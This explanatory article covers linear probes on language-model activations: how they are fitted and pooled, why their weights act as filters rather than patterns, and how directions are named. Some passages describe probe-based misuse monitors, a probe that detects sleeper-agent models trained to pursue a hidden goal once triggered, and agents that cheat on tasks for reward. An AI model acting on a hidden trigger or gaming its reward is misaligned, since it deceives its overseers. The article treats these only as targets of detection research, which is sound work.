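# The interpretability of linear probes and the limits of reading meaning from their projections

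## What is a linear probe, and what does it compute?

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to detect a single concept, for example whether a request concerns a cyberattack or whether a statement is false. Its input is a list of numbers that the network computes while processing a text. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products to get a score. Users take a high score as a sign that the concept is present. Probes come from interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. AI developers now also use them to watch for misuse of publicly available models, because probes need little computation.

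A probe for one concept typically has a few thousand weights and a formula that fits on one line, so its arithmetic is easy to check. But the arithmetic alone doesn't establish what the score means, and whether a probe is easier to inspect than a language model's written answer to a question depends on that meaning.

### Activations, layers and token positions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model starts with a stored list of numbers and revises it in a series of stages called layers. The list at a given layer and token position is called an activation. An activation is a vector, and its number of entries, several thousand in large models, is its dimension, d. A text of 200 tokens passing through 40 layers produces 8,000 activations, so anyone who builds a probe must first choose which layers and token positions to use.

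Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds to the activation instead of overwriting it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activation at a given layer as the token's initial vector plus everything added by the layers so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention modules carry information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at a single position. Because of attention, the activation at the last token of a question can hold information about the whole question, and some probes use that position alone. The additive structure also favours linear methods, because a vector added by an early component stays in the sum at later layers unless another component cancels it.

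### From labelled texts to a score

A linear probe maps an activation h to a score s:

s = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number called the bias, and the dot product w·h is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d. The formula is linear because each entry of the activation contributes in proportion to its size, whatever the other entries are. The dot product is the projection of h onto w.

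Building a probe starts with labelled texts, some that contain the concept and some that don't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) points out that this labelling can take substantial human effort. The need for labels also limits probing to concepts that someone has already thought of and defined precisely enough to label.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe training probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The positive examples were attacks, and the negative examples included ordinary traffic and harmless requests that are hard to tell from attacks, such as questions about defensive security. The team ran these texts through the language model, keeping its parameters frozen, and saved the activation of every token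 at one layer from the middle of the network. They then fitted several kinds of probe, with the linear one as a baseline. For each kind, an optimisation procedure made 1,000 passes through the training data, adjusting the probe's parameters to bring its scores into line with the labels.

The team needed a threshold to turn a score into a decision. They chose it on a separate validation set by minimising a weighted combination of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. The final test used prompts from neither of the earlier sets. Some were much longer than the earlier prompts, and some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards. A good result means little without a held-out test, because a probe with several thousand weights can usually fit a few hundred training examples even when their labels are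 assigned at random.

Researchers commonly fit the weights by logistic regression, ridge regression or difference of means. Logistic regression converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 with the function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and chooses the w and b that make the training labels most probable. The DeepMind team used this criterion. Ridge regression codes the labels as numbers, say +1 and −1, and minimises the sum of squared differences between labels and scores plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. The penalty matters when activations have more entries than there are training examples, because many weight vectors then fit the training data equally well. Difference of means requires no optimisation. It sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative ones. On the same data, these methods generally give different directions, sometimes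 with almost the same accuracy.

Suppose a network's activations have three entries, and the positive training examples average (2, 1, 1) while the negative ones average (0, 1, 2). The difference of means is w = (2, 0, −1). A common choice of bias gives the midpoint between the two averages a score of zero. That midpoint is (1, 1, 1.5) and its dot product with w is 0.5, so b = −0.5. Suppose a new text then produces the activation (1.5, 4, 0.5).

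| Entry | Weight | Activation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 |
| Score | | | 2 |

With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies the text as positive. The largest entry of the activation doesn't affect the score because the two training averages are equal in that entry. If logistic regression had produced the same weights, σ(2) ≈ 0.88 would be the estimated probability of a positive label. A difference-of-means score can't be interpreted this way because the method doesn't tie the score's scale to probabilities.

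A probe gives one score per token, so scoring a whole text requires a rule for combining them, called pooling. Mean pooling averages the scores, which for a linear probe gives the same result as scoring the average activation. In a long text, this can hide a single suspicious token. If one token scores 9 and 999 others score −1, the mean is −0.99. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they turned to rules such as taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. The probe they finally selected also passes each activation through a small neural network and learns how much weight to give each token, so it is not linear.

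Unlike accuracy, the widely used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect order gives 1. If two held-out positives score 2 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.9 and −1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Even a perfect AUROC does not guarantee correct decisions on new material. If every score rises by 3 on longer texts, the order stays the same, but a fixed threshold of zero starts to flag harmless requests.

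In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used very little data to build a linear probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears in the prompt and then to act on a hidden goal. Their contrasting examples showed the model answering yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and mentioned neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The difference between the mean activations for the two answers gave a direction that separated triggered from untriggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team attributed this to the activations of the two groups lying so far apart that many directions could separate them. The result is therefore weak evidence that this direction has a special connection with danger.

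### Why a direction might correspond to a concept

Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so it is not obvious that a weighted sum should pick out a concept. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis. In the wording that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, it holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. An activation is then approximately a sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed direction for one feature and each α is that feature's strength in the given text. On this view, a projection measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding more of φ to the activation should push the model's behaviour towards that feature.

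Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) show in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers use the term loosely. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that all features a network uses are linear directions, and it has counterexamples, such as language models that represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are linear, which is so hard to refute that Lee, Canby and colleagues question whether to call it a hypothesis. Measuring a concept with a linear probe also differs from changing it by adding a vector. Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that the two correspond under a suitable definition of angle and length, but their proof covers only a network's last layer, and the Gemini probes use activations from the middle.

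The evidence for linear representation also varies with the test. In older word-embedding models, which assign one vector to each word, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals that between "man" and "woman". One such model, GloVe, solved 75% of the items on an analogy test based on this regularity but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, the location in the network, the definition of the feature and the dataset. A successful probe supports the hypothesis for one such combination.

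A further hypothesis, superposition, is that networks store more features than their activations have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more than d features, some must overlap. For example, three features in a plane could have directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. The dot product of any two is −0.5, so the output of a probe aligned with one feature shifts by −0.5 whenever another is present at strength 1. In thousands of dimensions, a very large number of directions can be nearly perpendicular, so each overlap is small, but many small overlaps can add up. Superposition remains unproven in large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but this can also happen when features do not outnumber neurons.

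Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate such overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns, without labels, to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than d. Training balances a penalty on reconstruction error against a penalty on the total strength of the directions used. Researchers then name each direction after looking at the texts that activate it most. With a probe, they choose the concept first and then fit a direction to it. The best-known dictionary direction, found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and raising its strength steered the model's output towards the bridge.

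### Origins and present uses

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks in 2016, and later work often credits them with the linear probe. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier on a network's activations to distinguish images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, and used the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as the concept's vector. They then measured how much a small step in that direction changed the network's prediction of, say, "zebra". This went beyond probing because it measured the network's response as well as the classifier's success.

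Early studies used probes to describe what networks had learned. As of 2026, monitoring has become a major use, chiefly because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe adds only a short calculation. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a language model handled the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain, the error rate fell further, though the error bars were wide. The work did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence, but it informed the probes that Google has since deployed on Gemini.

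Other developers also use probes to monitor models. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines linear probes with external classifiers, and SC Media reported in June 2026 that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 first screen the model's internal activations, then a classifier makes the final decision on flagged traffic. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to agents that earn their reward by cheating on a task. *Undercurrent* (2026) provides software that lets operators run their own probes on live models and halt a response midway. Some newer monitors give up linearity for accuracy, so they no longer have a single weight vector to print. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) replaces the linear formula with a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token, and reports better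 results.

### Three senses of "inspectable"

Someone who calls a linear probe inspectable may mean that its parameters are visible, that others can repeat its computation, or that its meaning is known. The first condition is the easiest to meet, since anyone who has the probe can print w and b. Repeating the computation requires only simple arithmetic, but the input is an activation, which users of a commercial model normally can't access. They could check the addition in the table above but not reproduce a score from their own text.

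Knowing how a probe computes its score is different from knowing what the score means. The three-entry example includes every weight and step, but it doesn't show whether the probe detects deception, French or cyberattacks. Whoever chose and labelled the training texts gave the probe its name, and the individual weights are a poor guide to whether that name fits. Prompting a language model for a rating is nearly the opposite case, because the prompt specifies in English what the rating should measure, but the model uses billions of parameters to compute the answer.

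### Three claims about a successful probe

Descriptions of probes often mix claims of different strength. *Undercurrent* describes classifiers that recover whether a model "believes" a statement, with the verb in quotation marks, while Goodfire states in a title that models know when they are cheating, with no quotation marks around the verb. Belinkov found similar imprecision in earlier research, which treated good probe performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining the term.

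The most modest claim about a probe is that its score predicts the label. This claim is about a classifier and a dataset, and a held-out test can establish it for texts like those in the test. Belinkov asks whether a performance of 87.8 is high or low, and the answer depends on how well simpler methods perform. Prediction may be all that the operators of a monitor need. Barez and colleagues defend the sleeper-agent probes on this ground, since a safety filter has to detect a danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism behind it.

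A stronger claim is that the activation carries the concept. For the Gemini probe, this would mean that the score tracks harmful intent and not just the security vocabulary that often accompanies it. Barez and colleagues accept high accuracy as evidence that information is present, but warn that a probe can succeed by detecting a correlated property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Accuracy alone shows only that the activation contains something that predicts the label in the data used. Showing that this something is the named concept requires examples where the concept appears without the correlated property, or the reverse.

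The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept to produce its output. Belinkov observes that researchers train the probe separately from the network, without regard to the network's original task. A probe can also detect information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the concept, researchers have to change the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend probes only for generating hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept.

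## What do a probe's weights show?

Each of a probe's weights shows only how much one entry of the activation counts towards the score. An entry can count for a lot without carrying the concept at all, because it may carry the same noise as another entry, which lets the probe subtract the noise. The largest weights therefore don't necessarily mark the dimensions in which the network stores the concept.

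### A noise dimension with full weight

Take activations with two entries. The first is the sum of the concept's value c, which is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and some noise n, which is +2 or −2 with equal chance whatever c is. The second entry is the noise alone:

h₁ = c + n
h₂ = n

Four cases are possible, all equally likely.

| c | n | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
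| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The first entry, h₁, is a mediocre detector on its own, with an AUROC of 0.75, because a positive example with h₁ = −1 ranks below a negative one with h₁ = 1. The second entry, h₂, has an AUROC of 0.5 on its own. Subtracting h₂ from h₁ recovers c exactly, so the best weight vector is w = (1, −1). This gives the noise entry a weight as large in magnitude as that of the entry that carries the concept. The average of h₂ is the same for positive and negative examples, so its negative weight doesn't mean that the concept lowers h₂.

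To find out where the concept shows up, one can check how each entry varies together with the score. This requires the covariance matrix Σ, which has the variances of the entries on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. Here h₁ has variance 5, h₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Σ by the weights gives

Σw = (5·1 + 4·(−1), 4·1 + 4·(−1)) = (1, 0).

When the concept rises by one unit, the first entry rises by one and the second does not change. The positive examples average (1, 0) and the negative ones average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points in the same direction.

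A probe can also give zero weight to an entry that carries the concept. Suppose that h₁ = c and h₂ = c + n. The best weights are (1, 0), because the first entry gives the concept without any noise. Multiplying these weights by the covariance matrix gives (1, 1), which shows that both entries carry the concept.

### Filters and patterns

The example with the noise entry comes from neuroimaging, where researchers trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as maps of brain activity. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue. They called the weight vector a filter, because it is meant to let the signal through and block everything else. The pattern is the direction in which the measurements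 move when the signal changes. A single filter weight serves both purposes, amplifying the signal and blocking the rest, and a reader can't tell from the weight alone how much of it serves each.

For a probe with one score s, their formula for the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(s).

Each entry of the pattern a is the slope of the line that best predicts one activation entry from the score. Haufe and colleagues proved that only this choice of a leaves the rest of the activation uncorrelated with the score. If the activation entries are uncorrelated with each other, each pattern entry is the corresponding weight times the variance of that activation entry, up to a common factor, so the weights and the pattern have the same signs and zeros. If the variances are also equal, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction. Real neural recordings hardly ever meet these conditions.

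In a second example from the same paper, the two classes differ only in the first measurement, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the label. The second measurement is noise and has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the noise twice the weight of the informative measurement, with positive weights proportional to (1, 2), and raises the correlation to 0.92. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

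In the noise example above, the weights depend more on the noise than on the concept. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that the weights have to be perpendicular to the direction of the noise, here (1, 1), so they turn whenever that direction turns. If the noise were twice as strong in the second entry, the best weights would change from (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), although the concept had not moved. If instead the concept moved from the first entry to the second, the weights would only flip sign, from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Kindermans and colleagues also tested an image network, VGG16, and found that a direction learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weight vector did. They took this as evidence that structured noise largely shapes the weights of deep networks too.

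Haufe and colleagues measured how misleading the weights can be in a simulation with 64 channels on a grid. Each of 100 datasets combined a weak signal, a distractor six times as large, and random noise. The signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner. The patterns matched the signal's true location with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The correlations for the weights were 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights.

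All the filters had large weights in a corner that contained the distractor and no signal. Those weights recurred in every repetition and would have been statistically significant, so even a large, reproducible weight is not evidence that its dimension carries the concept. The few non-zero weights of a sparse probe are also not a reliable guide to where a network represents a concept, because a sparse filter can extract a signal spread over many channels, and a dense filter can extract one present in a single channel.

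### An objection to the pattern

The pattern also has a weakness. Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* that the pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions. If the activations have mean zero, Σw is the average of the activations, each multiplied by its score. So any two probes that give the same scores on the same data have the same pattern, even if their weights are very different.

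Researchers trained linear models to predict age from brain scans of 2,600 people. One model could use only a box around the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain, and another could use only one hemisphere. Both had errors within 6% of those of an unrestricted model. The two models' patterns looked almost identical and covered the whole brain, including large areas that each model did not use.

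The objection rules out using the pattern to explain how a probe reaches its score, because a dimension with zero weight has no direct effect on the score, whatever its value in the pattern. The objection doesn't refute Haufe and colleagues' claim about where the signal appears in the data. But users of the method do confuse that claim with an explanation of the score. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a recent neuroimaging study, applies the transformation to its prediction models and treats the results as measures of each feature's importance.

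It also follows that most of an accurate probe's pattern can be computed from the labelled activations without fitting a probe. For ordinary least squares without a penalty, the weights are Σ⁻¹ times the covariance of the activations with the label, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying the weights by Σ to get the pattern cancels the inverse and leaves the covariance with the label. For two classes, this covariance has the same direction as the difference between the class means.

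If a probe is inaccurate, its pattern also shows what else its score follows. In the worked example, a crude probe that reads only the first entry has weights (1, 0) and the score c + n. Its pattern is (5, 4)/5 = (1, 0.8), so the noise dimension has a large value in the pattern even though its weight is zero. Haufe and colleagues therefore advise checking how well a classifier predicts before interpreting its pattern.

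### Measurements on language models

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far filters and patterns diverge in language models. They used 150 probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks and three late layers in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To get labels, they had a model reason step by step and copied the activation at each token into a second run that had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. Logistic probes predicted this label on unseen questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen in the main layer tested.

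They compared directions using the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Comparison (median cosine) | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weight vector and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of refitted weight vectors | 0.82 | 0.84 |
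| Least similar pair of refitted patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A cosine of 0.30 is well above what two random directions in thousands of dimensions would give, but it corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Only 9% of the weight vector's squared length (0.30 squared) lies along the pattern, and for Qwen about 5% does. The rest of the vector cancels other variation or reflects chance in the training data. The pattern is nearly identical to the difference of means, which is informative because these probes used logistic regression with a penalty, for which the cancellation in the least-squares algebra is not exact.

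The two lower rows concern stability. Mehrafarin and Konstas divided each task's questions into five parts and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. Any two versions of a probe therefore shared three quarters of their training questions. The patterns hardly changed between versions, but even with this overlap, the weights of the least similar pair differed noticeably. Weights would probably vary more between versions trained on entirely separate questions. Part of the variation in weights may come from the penalty strength, which the procedure chose separately for each version.

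A probe's direction is more likely to be unstable when the probe is trained on few examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains probes for moral categories on 64 examples each, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Under these conditions, a probe can be accurate even when its direction is mostly noise. To check for this, the study redraws the training pairs 200 times with replacement, refits the probe each time, and compares each new direction with the original. It treats layers where the direction changes a lot with caution.

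*RAPTOR* (2026) uses a similar check for its method of tuning logistic probes. It drops a random fifth of the examples, refits, and repeats this 20 times for each of 768 layers across several models and datasets. The method's directions were more stable than those of a competing method, xRFM. However, the comparison kept xRFM's directions in rescaled coordinates and the others in the original ones, which may explain some of the gap.

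Seemingly technical choices also change the direction of a probe's weights. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the stability of Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors depended not only on the number of random images used for contrast, but also on the fitting method, solver, penalty, input scaling and stopping rule. It recommends spreading a modest number of random images over several independent runs. Two teams with the same labelled data can therefore publish different weights for the same concept even if neither made an error.

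### Correlated dimensions and rescaled inputs

When two dimensions are strongly correlated, their individual weights are nearly arbitrary. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are almost equal in every activation. The weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then give almost the same scores. A penalty on squared weights favours the even split (0.5, 0.5), while a penalty that favours sparse weights may keep one dimension and drop the other. A reader who sees only the weights might conclude that the concept is spread out under the first penalty and localised under the second.

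The ordinary cosine overstates the disagreement between such probes. It is 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), although their scores nearly coincide. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026), a study of linear detectors for AI-generated images, therefore weights the cosine by the covariance matrix:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) · √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

Across five refits of the main detector, the correlation between two probes' scores on the data was 0.989. A second version of the detector combined eight separate axes. Its overall direction was also stable, at 0.963, but the individual axes agreed at only 0.289, so naming them would have meant naming something that changed with every refit. The figures of 0.82 and 0.84 for the language-model probes are ordinary cosines between their weights, so those probes' scores may have agreed more closely.

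Rescaling the inputs also changes the weights. Many researchers standardise activations before fitting a probe, by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Mehrafarin and Konstas do this so that the penalty applies equally to all dimensions and a few with high variance don't dominate. Without standardisation, a dimension that varies little needs a large weight to affect the score, and the penalty discourages large weights.

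If the activations are standardised before the probe is fitted, the fitted weights apply to the standardised activations. Dividing each weight by its dimension's standard deviation gives the weight for the original activations, which can change how the weights rank by size. A standardised weight of 0.5 on a dimension with standard deviation 10 becomes 0.05, while a weight of 0.2 on a dimension with standard deviation 0.1 becomes 2. A ranking of weights therefore means little unless its author specifies which version it uses. Comparing the weights with the difference of means also requires both vectors to be in the same coordinates.

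Standardising doesn't remove correlations, so it doesn't turn a filter into a pattern. In the worked example, the standard deviations are about 2.24 and 2, and the standardised weights are 2.24 and −2. The noise dimension still gets almost as much weight as the informative one.

Patterns have a scaling problem too. With covariance, a dimension that varies enormously can dominate the pattern even if it correlates only slightly with the label, hiding a smaller dimension that follows the concept closely. Replacing covariance with correlation puts all dimensions on the same scale, but in the 64-channel simulation this lowered the match with the true signal to 0.87, because the correlation dropped wherever the distractor was strong.

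### Probe or difference of means?

Since the two directions differ so much, it matters which one a researcher picks. At the interpretability company Goodfire, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, placed both on a single scale. They rate a direction v of length 1 by two quantities. Its predictivity R² is the squared correlation between the label and the projection onto v, and its variance V is the amount by which activations vary along v. A method called continuum regression then looks for the direction that maximises

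R²(v) · V(v)^γ.

The number γ sets how much the variance counts. At γ = 0 only predictivity matters, and the result is the least-squares probe. At γ = 1 the two count equally, and Fel and colleagues proved that the result is the difference of means. As γ grows without limit, the labels cease to matter and the result is the direction of greatest variance. The worked example from the beginning of this section gives these values:

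| Direction | Obtained at | R² | V | R² · V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, −0.71) | γ = 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | γ = 1 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| (0.75, 0.66) | γ → ∞ | 0.07 | 8.53 | 0.56 |

The probe predicts the label perfectly using a direction in which the activations barely change. The difference of means predicts the label much less accurately here, but it is the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

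Goodfire tested the consequences on Waterbirds, an image benchmark for telling land birds from water birds. In Goodfire's version, every land bird in the training set appears on a land background and every water bird on a water background, so a classifier can predict every training label from the background alone. The team estimated a direction for the background from separate, balanced images and penalised the classifier for relying on it. They then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handled worst.

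With the image network frozen, a penalty along the difference of means gave about 90% accuracy, and a penalty along the direction of a logistic probe trained on the same images gave about 80%. Directions from the γ = 0 end of the range did worst, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly with γ, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell.

Suppose a later linear readout in the worked example should ignore c. A penalty that forces its weights to be perpendicular to the filter (1, −1) doesn't achieve this. The readout (1, 1) satisfies the penalty, but its output is c + 2n, which still changes with the concept. A readout perpendicular to the pattern (1, 0) can use only the second entry, which doesn't contain c.

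The Waterbirds result concerns one visual attribute in one benchmark, and it compares directions for suppressing a concept, not for detecting it. The plateau also means that the result doesn't identify the difference of means as the only correct direction. With the nonlinear classifier, a γ near 1.5 did about 1.5 points better than the difference of means. Fel and colleagues preferred the difference of means because no other direction on the plateau has a simple formula.

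It also depends on balanced data. The background images showed the same birds in both settings, so little else differed between the two averages. If the positive examples in a text dataset are also longer than the negative ones, the difference of means and the pattern both include the effect of length on the activations.

### Which vector to inspect

The right vector depends on whether the question concerns the probe's arithmetic, the activations or the network's behaviour.

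| Question | What to inspect |
|---|---|
| How did the probe arrive at this score? | The weights multiplied by the activation, entry by entry |
| Which dimensions can't affect the score directly? | Those with a weight of exactly zero |
| How do activations change with the concept? | The difference of means on balanced data, or the pattern of an accurate probe |
| What else does the score follow? | The probe's own pattern, compared with the difference of means |
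| Do two probes detect the same thing in these data? | The covariance-weighted cosine of their weight vectors |
| Does the network use the concept? | None of these vectors, since the answer requires an intervention |

Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of vector. The encoder acts as a filter, computing how strongly a feature is present, and the decoder acts as a pattern, writing the feature back into the activation. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder's vector to detect a feature and the decoder's to specify it.

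Even the correct pattern is less informative for a language model than for a brain. Each entry in a brain pattern belongs to an electrode or a small volume of tissue with a known position. When Haufe and colleagues analysed real scalp recordings, a single electrical source inside the head could account for each pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but for the filters only poorly (0.27 to 0.56). They could therefore check the patterns independently, against physics and anatomy. An entry in a language model's activation has no such position and usually no known meaning, so the pattern identifies a direction without showing what that direction represents.

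## How can a direction be given a meaning in words?

A probe named after its training labels may respond to something else. A toxicity probe, for example, may respond mainly to swear words. To check the name, researchers can examine the probe's direction. Some methods treat the direction as if it were an activation and look for words that match it. Others use it as the probe does, as a set of weights, and look for texts or features that raise the score. The two kinds of method can give different results for fitted weights, which act as a filter to detect the concept and can point well away from the direction in which activations change with it.

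### Projecting onto the vocabulary

A language model stores a vector u_t for every token t in its vocabulary. To predict the next token, it takes the dot product of each u_t with the final activation, and a larger product makes that token more probable. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to activations from earlier layers. According to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), the logit lens showed that these activations already resemble next-token predictions. A later version, the tuned lens, first corrects each layer's activations with a learned linear map and a shift.

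Applying the logit lens to a probe means computing u_t·w for every token and listing the tokens with the highest and lowest values. If "idiot" and "stupid" had the highest values, that would support naming the direction "toxicity".

Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, used the logit lens to interpret probes for important steps in mathematical reasoning. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Their main probe, a small nonlinear network, reached at least 80% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60% from the text of the same steps. They applied the logit lens to a linear variant of the probe with one weight vector per layer. The top tokens at one layer included "Haarlem", "Hughes" and "Cartoon", and no layer of any model gave a meaningful list.

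This failure doesn't show that the probe is inaccurate. Importance may not correspond to any single word, and activations in early layers may not align with the output vocabulary. The projection also shows which tokens would become more probable if someone added w to the final activation, whereas a probe uses w only to read activations. Weights in w that cancel noise could therefore fill the list with irrelevant tokens.

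The J-lens, a newer method from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), also returns a ranked list of tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) applied it to directions built from known concepts. For "imperative phrases and calls to action", the top tokens were adjectives such as "captivating", "thrilling" and "insightful". These words suit advertising copy, but a language model asked to identify the concept from them chose "instances of the word 'show'". A list of tokens can convey a topic more easily than it can convey a grammatical form.

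### Searching for the highest-scoring texts

In a corpus search, researchers run the model over a large collection of texts, use the direction as a set of weights to compute a score at every token, and keep the passages around the highest scores. A person or a language model then looks for what the passages have in common. De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of web text and kept the eight highest-scoring passages of 64 tokens each. They ranked by cosine, which ignores the length of the activation, so a ranking by a probe's own score could differ.

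A search for matching passages can find only what the corpus contains. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues looked for passages that matched given activations, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.50 in a corpus of 1.25 million tokens and 0.57 in one of 10 million. Each doubling of the corpus raised the average by about 0.025. For one direction, built from statements in favour of removing safety precautions, the top passage was about the Torah.

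Top passages also come from the extreme of the scale. In a test on 512 sparse autoencoder features, a language model described each feature from its 16 top passages, then used only the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. It recognised 71% of the activating passages overall, but only 37% of those in the lowest quarter of the feature's range. A probe's threshold usually lies in the middle of its scale, so the top passages are least informative about the cases where its decision is close. Reading passages from just above and below the threshold, and from the bottom of the scale, would partly address this.

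### Splitting the score into named features

When a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of dictionary directions, it also splits the probe's score. If each d is a dictionary direction and each f is its strength in the given text, then

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … plus a constant.

Suppose a text activates an "insult" feature at strength 3 and a "quotation" feature at strength 2, and the dot products of w with their directions are 2 and −1. The insult then adds 6 to the score and the quotation subtracts 2.

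The split leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a dictionary of 131,072 features that accounted for 70% of the variance in activations. The remaining 30% can matter a great deal to a probe, because the probe may rely on a direction in which activations vary little, and ignoring such a direction adds little to the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

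A forum post, *making linear probes interpretable*, avoids the problem by training a new probe on the feature strengths instead of the activations. An elastic net penalty sets most weights to zero, and the remaining weights belong to features that already have labels. This explains the new probe's scores but not those of an existing probe fitted to raw activations. Also, when two features usually occur together, the choice between them is just as arbitrary as the choice between correlated dimensions.

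Both approaches depend on the feature labels. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that researchers usually test a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active. A label for something that merely accompanies the feature's real trigger can pass that test but fail on different data.

### Writing the direction as a sum of activations

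Training texts can be used instead of a dictionary to describe a direction. A difference of means is a weighted sum of all the training activations, and so is a weight vector fitted with a penalty on squared weights. Such a sum may have thousands of terms, too many to read. Leask and Al Moubayed report a method that rewrites a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations without losing performance on the task.

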